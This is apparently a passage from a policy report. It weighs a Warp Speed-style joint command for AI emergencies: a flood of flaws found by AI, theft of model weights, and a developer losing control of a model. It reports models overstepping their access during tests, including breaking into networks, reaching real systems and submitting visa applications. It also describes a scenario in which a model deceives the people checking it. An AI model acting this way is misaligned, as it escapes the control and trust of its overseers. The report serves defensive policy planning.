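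Some people think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry. They can point to the FDA, which resisted White House pressure in 2020 partly because it had published its standard and could refuse an authorization. CAISI has no such power, and if it does not publish, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has overruled it. The Federation of American Scientists also calls for openness in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that people should not have to take AI's most important outputs on "institutional faith".

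### The Super Intelligence Force beside the command of 2020

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies at an event where Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation over regulation (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), as well as the defense secretary, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, DOD's technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management.

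The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

| | Operation Warp Speed | Super Intelligence Force |
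|---|---|---|
| Goal | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | Keep America ahead in AI, and protect and benefit Americans |
| Money | Almost $10 billion at first, later up to $18 billion | None announced |
| Contracting power | DOD signed contracts and HHS paid | None announced; members' agencies keep their own |
| Staff | 76 people from the armed services by September 2021, and hundreds at HHS | Senior officials with other jobs; no separate staff announced |
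| End date | First set for January 2021, finally December 2021 | None announced, though its report has a deadline |

By these measures the Force is a task force rather than a joint command. That may be all Trump wants from it. The White House Coronavirus Task Force came months before Operation Warp Speed, and the Force's report could still recommend something stronger. The Force's members can take problems straight to the President, much as Azar and Esper could. They also run agencies with their own money and legal powers, so the Force could achieve a lot if they agreed.

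The Force's vague goal is a more serious weakness than its missing budget. Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Officials in 2020 could count doses, but nobody can say when the country has led for long enough. The two aims can also conflict, for instance if a company wants to release a model that testers think is dangerous. The Force has to weigh both, and it has no counterpart to the FDA that can refuse a release.

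Its timetable is also slow for an emergency. The Force has 120 days just to write its report, which is longer than the time between the first emergency declaration of 2020 and the start of Operation Warp Speed.

Officials could still turn parts of the present arrangement into a command fairly quickly. NSA has some of the government's best computer security staff, and it is in the same department as the contracting officers who bought the vaccines. The civilian side would be harder, because the centre that tests AI has far less money and experience than BARDA.

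## Testing the model on three AI emergencies

Copying Operation Warp Speed makes sense if an AI emergency resembles the vaccine emergency in five ways:

1. Officials can write down the goal and check whether they have reached it.
2. Money can buy what is missing.
3. The government can direct the people who must act, or sign contracts with them.
4. There are weeks to organise.
5. The loss of oversight is limited and ends.

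These conditions mostly held for vaccines. Officials could count doses, and the FDA could judge whether a vaccine worked. Public money got factories ready sooner. DOD could sign contracts with companies, though nobody in Washington could order a state's clinics to work faster. The trials took months, so a command announced in May could still make a difference by December. The partnership closed at the end of 2021.

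If the government lacks only time in an AI emergency, it can organise beforehand. But preparation does little if nobody sells what the government needs, or if officials have no legal power over the people who have it.

The three emergencies below are a flood of software flaws, the theft of an AI model, and a developer's loss of control over one. The timelines are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people can repair them

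In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and planted no way in for the models to find. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

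| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore measures what attackers could do if they stole such a model, got round its safeguards or downloaded a publicly available equivalent.

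Defenders have these tools too. Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month of testing (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the operating system on most web servers, recently fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In September, attacks had not yet risen to match the record pace of repairs. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, all of which exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

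Many of those weaknesses already have patches. The NCSC's annual report says that even hackers linked to foreign governments often get in because a system's owner has not installed a patch in time. Suppose a software maker needs 10 days to write and test a patch and a hospital takes another 40 to install it, which gives attackers 50 days to get in. Using public money to cut the maker's time to 2 days would still leave them 42 days, while using it to halve the hospital's time would leave them 30. Faster patches can also hurt a slow hospital, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

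| Time since the alarm | What happens | What a joint command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Attackers with a strong model can cross a company network in 5 to 15 hours, before any patch exists | Tell owners which systems to disconnect first |
| Days | Software makers write patches and run short of people to test them | Pay for engineers and computing time, and rank the flaws by likely harm |
| Weeks | Hospitals, banks and utilities install the patches, often by hand | Send money and technicians to owners who want them |

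Of the three emergencies, this one is most like the vaccine effort. Officials could set a goal almost as concrete as 300 million doses, such as patching the 500 most dangerous flaws in 95 percent of American hospitals within 60 days.

Checking the patches is harder. A tester can repeat the original attack to see whether it fails, but must also check that the patch breaks nothing else. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals. Before installing an emergency patch, hospital staff would reasonably want to know who had checked it.

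The FDA gave doctors that assurance about vaccines, but no agency does the same for software. The Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to confirm flaws and decide which to repair first, but not to declare a repair good enough. A new body could judge repairs against a published standard. The standard might require that the original attack fails, that the program passes its usual tests and that a sample of hospitals has run the patch for two days without trouble. The body should be separate from whoever pays for the patches and wants them released.

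Money can buy much of what is missing. Britain is already spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across its critical infrastructure, and £60 million on the first phase of a network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. In a smaller project, the government tested AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems.

The reasoning behind the vaccine portfolio also applies here. Suppose one company's model finds 60 percent of the serious flaws in a program. A second, equally good model would raise the total to 84 percent if the two missed flaws independently. If both had learned from similar data and missed the same flaws, the second would add nothing. A command should therefore pay for different kinds of tools and check how much their findings overlap before buying more.

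As in December 2020, a command could not direct the people responsible for the last step, which here is installing the patches. Operation Warp Speed dealt with 64 jurisdictions, whereas this effort would involve thousands of separate owners. Phones and web browsers mostly update themselves, but hospital scanners and power station controls do not, and their owners cannot simply restart them. A command could pay service companies to install the patches for willing owners, much as Operation Warp Speed used pharmacy chains to vaccinate people in care homes.

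A command could be useful even after a slow start because the backlog would last for months, but the delay would do more harm than it did with vaccines. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow by about two-thirds in 105 days, the time it took to announce Operation Warp Speed.

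Oversight would be harder in one respect, because officials cannot publish a list of unrepaired flaws. Auditors would have to work in private at first, but officials could release most of the records once owners had installed the patches.

### A stolen model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, so the theft may be complete before anyone notices.

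| Time since the theft | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The company sees unusual traffic leaving its network and decides whom to tell | The company |
| Days | Investigators work out what the thieves took, while the thieves get the model running | The FBI and intelligence agencies, if the company shares its records |
| Weeks | The thieves use the model, sell it or publish it | Owners of the systems that it could attack |

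Recovering the weights is a poor goal because no one can prove that a thief has deleted every copy. A better goal is to repair the flaws the model can exploit before the thieves exploit them, because officials could check whether it had been met. The response then becomes the same patching effort as before, with an earlier deadline.

How much earlier depends on how far the best models are ahead of those anyone can download. In AISI's tests during 2025, the lead in hacking skills was 6 to 10 months. AISI reports that later tests found a smaller lead. If it is now four months, defenders lose about four months of preparation when a model is stolen. After that, the stolen model gives criminals little they could not get for free. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether public models will match the recent jumps in ability, so the lead could be longer.

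Money is most useful before model weights are stolen, when it can pay for guards, isolated networks and better checks on staff. After a theft, the government can still pay for patches, but it cannot make the weights secret again. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends protecting weights before developers build dangerous systems, because a theft could leave the government with few ways to respond.

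The President can give orders to the intelligence agencies, so a joint command would have firmer authority over the investigation than Operation Warp Speed had over the states. It would have less authority over the company whose model was stolen. The June 2026 memorandum directs officials to work with "willing" companies to protect models from theft, and a company that has just had a model stolen may want to consult its lawyers before it cooperates. Emergent took ten days to tell HHS about a contaminated batch of vaccine, even though HHS was paying for the factory space.

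A recent episode suggests that the government may depend on luck to learn of such problems. In June 2026 officials learned that someone had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's new models. Masnick (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt that the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

### A system its developer cannot control

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system acts against its instructions and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it. The incidents of 2026 were milder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model also submitted visa applications during testing.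 That incident prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). These accounts don't suggest that the companies were unable to switch the models off.

In a more serious scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, a company uses a new model to automate its own research, and the model's abilities grow faster than the staff's understanding of it. Tests show that the model could deceive the people checking it, but those people cannot tell whether it is doing so. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to call. The managers fear that if they stop, a less careful rival will overtake them.

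In the first hours, only the developer's staff, and perhaps the company that hosts their computers, could do much. Over the next few days, investigators would need to find out what the system had done and whether anything it set up was still running. Within weeks, someone would have to decide whether the developer could run it again and find out whether rivals' systems had the same fault.

The Operation Warp Speed model fits this emergency worst, because the operation bought products and here the government would want a company to stop making or using one. Compensating the company might make its managers more willing to stop, but officials would still need the power to compel it, and they would need that power within hours.

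Officials would depend for information on the developer, which would have the most to lose. Unlike the vaccine companies, which did not create the virus, the developer would have built the system. It would know the system best and would probably face lawsuits over it. Wasil and colleagues propose that government inspectors work inside AI companies, as they do at nuclear power stations. The inspectors would know the staff and the systems before anything went wrong, but they might not understand a new model well enough to challenge its makers.

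No agency has the FDA's job of deciding when a halted AI system is safe to restart. The clearest published threshold for dangerous hacking ability is the "Critical" level that OpenAI set for its own models. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. AISI's results support the company's view that both Astra models meet that threshold. But a threshold for danger does not specify what evidence would justify turning a model back on.

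### Experts with a stake in the decision

In all three emergencies, the government would need people who understand the newest models, and most of them work for the companies that build them. The hiring study *Building AI Surge Capacity* found that the usual ways of bringing in outsiders would not work in time. One law lets agencies borrow staff, but not from for-profit companies. Agencies can hire temporary consultants from those companies, but not for work that regular employees already do. Even the quicker routes usually take three to six months. A top secret clearance can take over a year, and only citizens can get one, which rules out many AI experts living in the United States.

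Many of these people also own shares or options in their employers. The study notes that few would want to sell everything for a posting of a few weeks. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell quickly, whereas Moncef Slaoui could sell his Moderna holding within days.

The conflicts of interest could also be larger than Slaoui's, whose part of the GSK award was worth at most about 2 percent of his holding. An expert with $5 million of shares in an AI company would lose $1 million if the government halted its main model and the company's value fell by a fifth. An expert from a rival company would probably gain. Appointing both would not make the advice neutral, since the two experts might agree that nobody should regulate the industry.

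The study recommends a reserve whose members would join as special government employees. The criminal conflict-of-interest law, which did not cover Slaoui, would then cover them. Members with shares could explain how a system works and how to shut it down safely, but should have no say in whether to halt it. Advice on whether to halt it could come from researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profit groups, who have less money at stake but may know less about the newest models.

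### What the Defense Production Act can do to an AI company

The government has used the Defense Production Act on AI companies once and threatened to use it again. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under Title VII of the act, which lets the government gather information. It required developers to report on their training, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. In January 2024 officials prepared to start collecting the test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The order is no longer in force.

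At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to lift its limits on how DOD could use Claude. If it refused, DOD might use the Act to take the software anyway, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). By Friday the administration had apparently dropped that idea and chosen to label the company a supply chain risk, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

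*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is the clearest account of what the Act allows. The rough summary below combines his analysis with the Act's other parts.

| What officials might want | Part of the Act | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on tests and security | Title VII | Fairly strong, with the 2023 order as a precedent |
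| First place in the queue for an existing model | Title I, priority ratings | Well established |
| An existing model without the company's limits on its use | Title I, allocation and compulsory contracts | Disputed, perhaps leaning towards the government |
| A model retrained to drop its safeguards | Title I, compulsory contracts | Weak, because this looks like a new product |
| More tools for finding and repairing flaws | Title III | Strong, if Congress provides the money |
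| Control of a company's data centres by seizure | Title II | None, since that power expired in 1953 |
| A halt to a dangerous model | None designed for it | Very weak |

The disputed rows depend on whether the government is asking for something the company already sells, because by default a company may refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its limits are part of its product, while DOD could argue that the model would be the same without them. Retraining also raises free speech questions if courts treat a company's training choices as expression. Rozenshtein adds that the allocation power has barely been used since the Korean War, so nobody knows how courts would interpret it.

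Officials would struggle to use that power to shut down a dangerous model by reserving all of a company's computers for government work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act requires the President to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market. A model that must be switched off would be hard to describe in those terms.

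The Act fits a flood of software flaws better. Officials could give a contract for computing time a priority rating, so that scans of hospital software ran before work for the AI company's other customers. They could also use Title III to pay for more repair tools. In 2020 the Act gave officials no access to a plant or its records beyond what the plant's contracts already allowed, but a new reporting order under Title VII could require companies to report which models they had and how well they protected them. If a model were stolen, already having that information would save some of the first few days.

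The law on sharing information about cyber threats expires on 11 December 2026, the same day as the Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If the Act lapses, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts, but they can arguably place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that are already rated, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An umbrella contract for emergency scanning, signed while the Act is in force, might therefore let agencies place rated orders for scanning during a lapse.

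The government came closest to halting an AI model when it used export controls. Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing in June 2026, Anthropic shut down access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the administration put export controls on them. So the government could stop a public release quickly without a law written for the purpose. But export controls would do little about a model that a developer was running only on its own computers.

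### Should there be a command in advance?

The best reason to build a command now is that much of the damage in each emergency could happen before a new organisation held its first meeting. Authority over AI is as fragmented as authority over vaccines was in early 2020, with the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and CISA each holding part of it. Wasil and colleagues recommend a permanent AI emergency unit with written plans, agreed triggers for using them, regular drills and a hotline for worried employees. None of this requires the government to take control of a company, and most of it is cheap.

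Britain has got some of the benefit of a joint command without merging its agencies. AISI and the NCSC are in different parts of government, but the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy. On the day AISI published the results, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But issuing advice together is easier than spending money or giving orders together, so the example is stronger evidence for close working than against a joint command.

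The main objection is that a command with power over AI companies could use that power for other ends. Events in 2026 make this a practical worry. Hegseth threatened Anthropic for refusing his terms, though there was no emergency. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Information reported that in October Emil Michael, a senior DOD official on the Super Intelligence Force, promised to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. An official who wants a company's help with weapons should not also decide whether its model is too dangerous to run.

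The Defense Production Act has also drifted from its original purpose. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money going to a gas pipeline between Pennsylvania and New York, among other projects. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Presidents could stretch powers meant for an AI emergency in the same way, and the consequences would be greater because so many other industries now depend on AI.

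Military leadership would also create a conflict of interest. A command would want DOD for its contracting staff and NSA for its security experts, who are some of the best. But NSA also spies by exploiting software flaws, so it would sometimes have a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired, and hospitals and banks might hesitate to give it access to their networks. In 2020, the generals were suspected at worst of displacing scientists, not of wanting the virus to spread.

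The companies could also capture the command. They would supply its tools and many of its experts, and one of them might have caused the emergency. If a command relied on one company's model to scan hospital software, it would be slow to switch that model off. HHS kept paying Emergent through months of bad inspections partly because it had few other plants to turn to. Some people already see emergency powers as a way to help the industry. In *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), the lawyer Stewart Baker urged Trump to use the Defense Production Act to end a wave of copyright claims against AI companies.

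### What a redesigned version would keep

These objections apply mostly to powers over companies, and the flood of software flaws needs few of those. A version built for that emergency could keep much of what worked in 2020:

- teams that mix technical staff with contracting officers, one for each major software maker;
- payment in advance for patches and tests, especially for volunteers who maintain free software and have no budget;
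- several competing tools, chosen because they find different flaws;
- umbrella contracts, signed beforehand, that pay for scanning and for crews to install patches;
- a published goal, a fixed end date and an audit that starts on the first day.

A civilian should lead the command, with NSA supplying expertise. CISA is the obvious agency to house it, but would need to recover the staff it has lost. A separate body would have to certify patches. The command should start by paying for their installation, to avoid repeating the delay of 2020, when Congress provided most of the money for clinics after the vaccine had arrived.

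Responding to a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model requires legal duties and powers more than government purchasing. Congress could require companies to report stolen weights within hours and give one official the power to pause a model for 72 hours. A longer pause would need a judge's approval, with evidence from experts who own no shares in AI companies. The official should not work for DOD or the command, since both would be customers of the companies the official oversees.

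A mistaken pause would be expensive, but perhaps less so than it sounds. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $400 million in three days. If a real loss of control would do $100 billion of damage, the pause is worth ordering when the chance of a real alarm exceeds about 1 in 250. Customers would lose money too, and some hospitals might lose a service they rely on. If customers lost five times as much as the developer, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 40. The government could compensate developers for false alarms so that their managers had less reason to hide problems.

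A pause would bind only companies within reach of American law, so it could not stop a developer in China. Nor can anyone recall a model whose weights are already public. In both cases, the government would have to rely on patches already in place.
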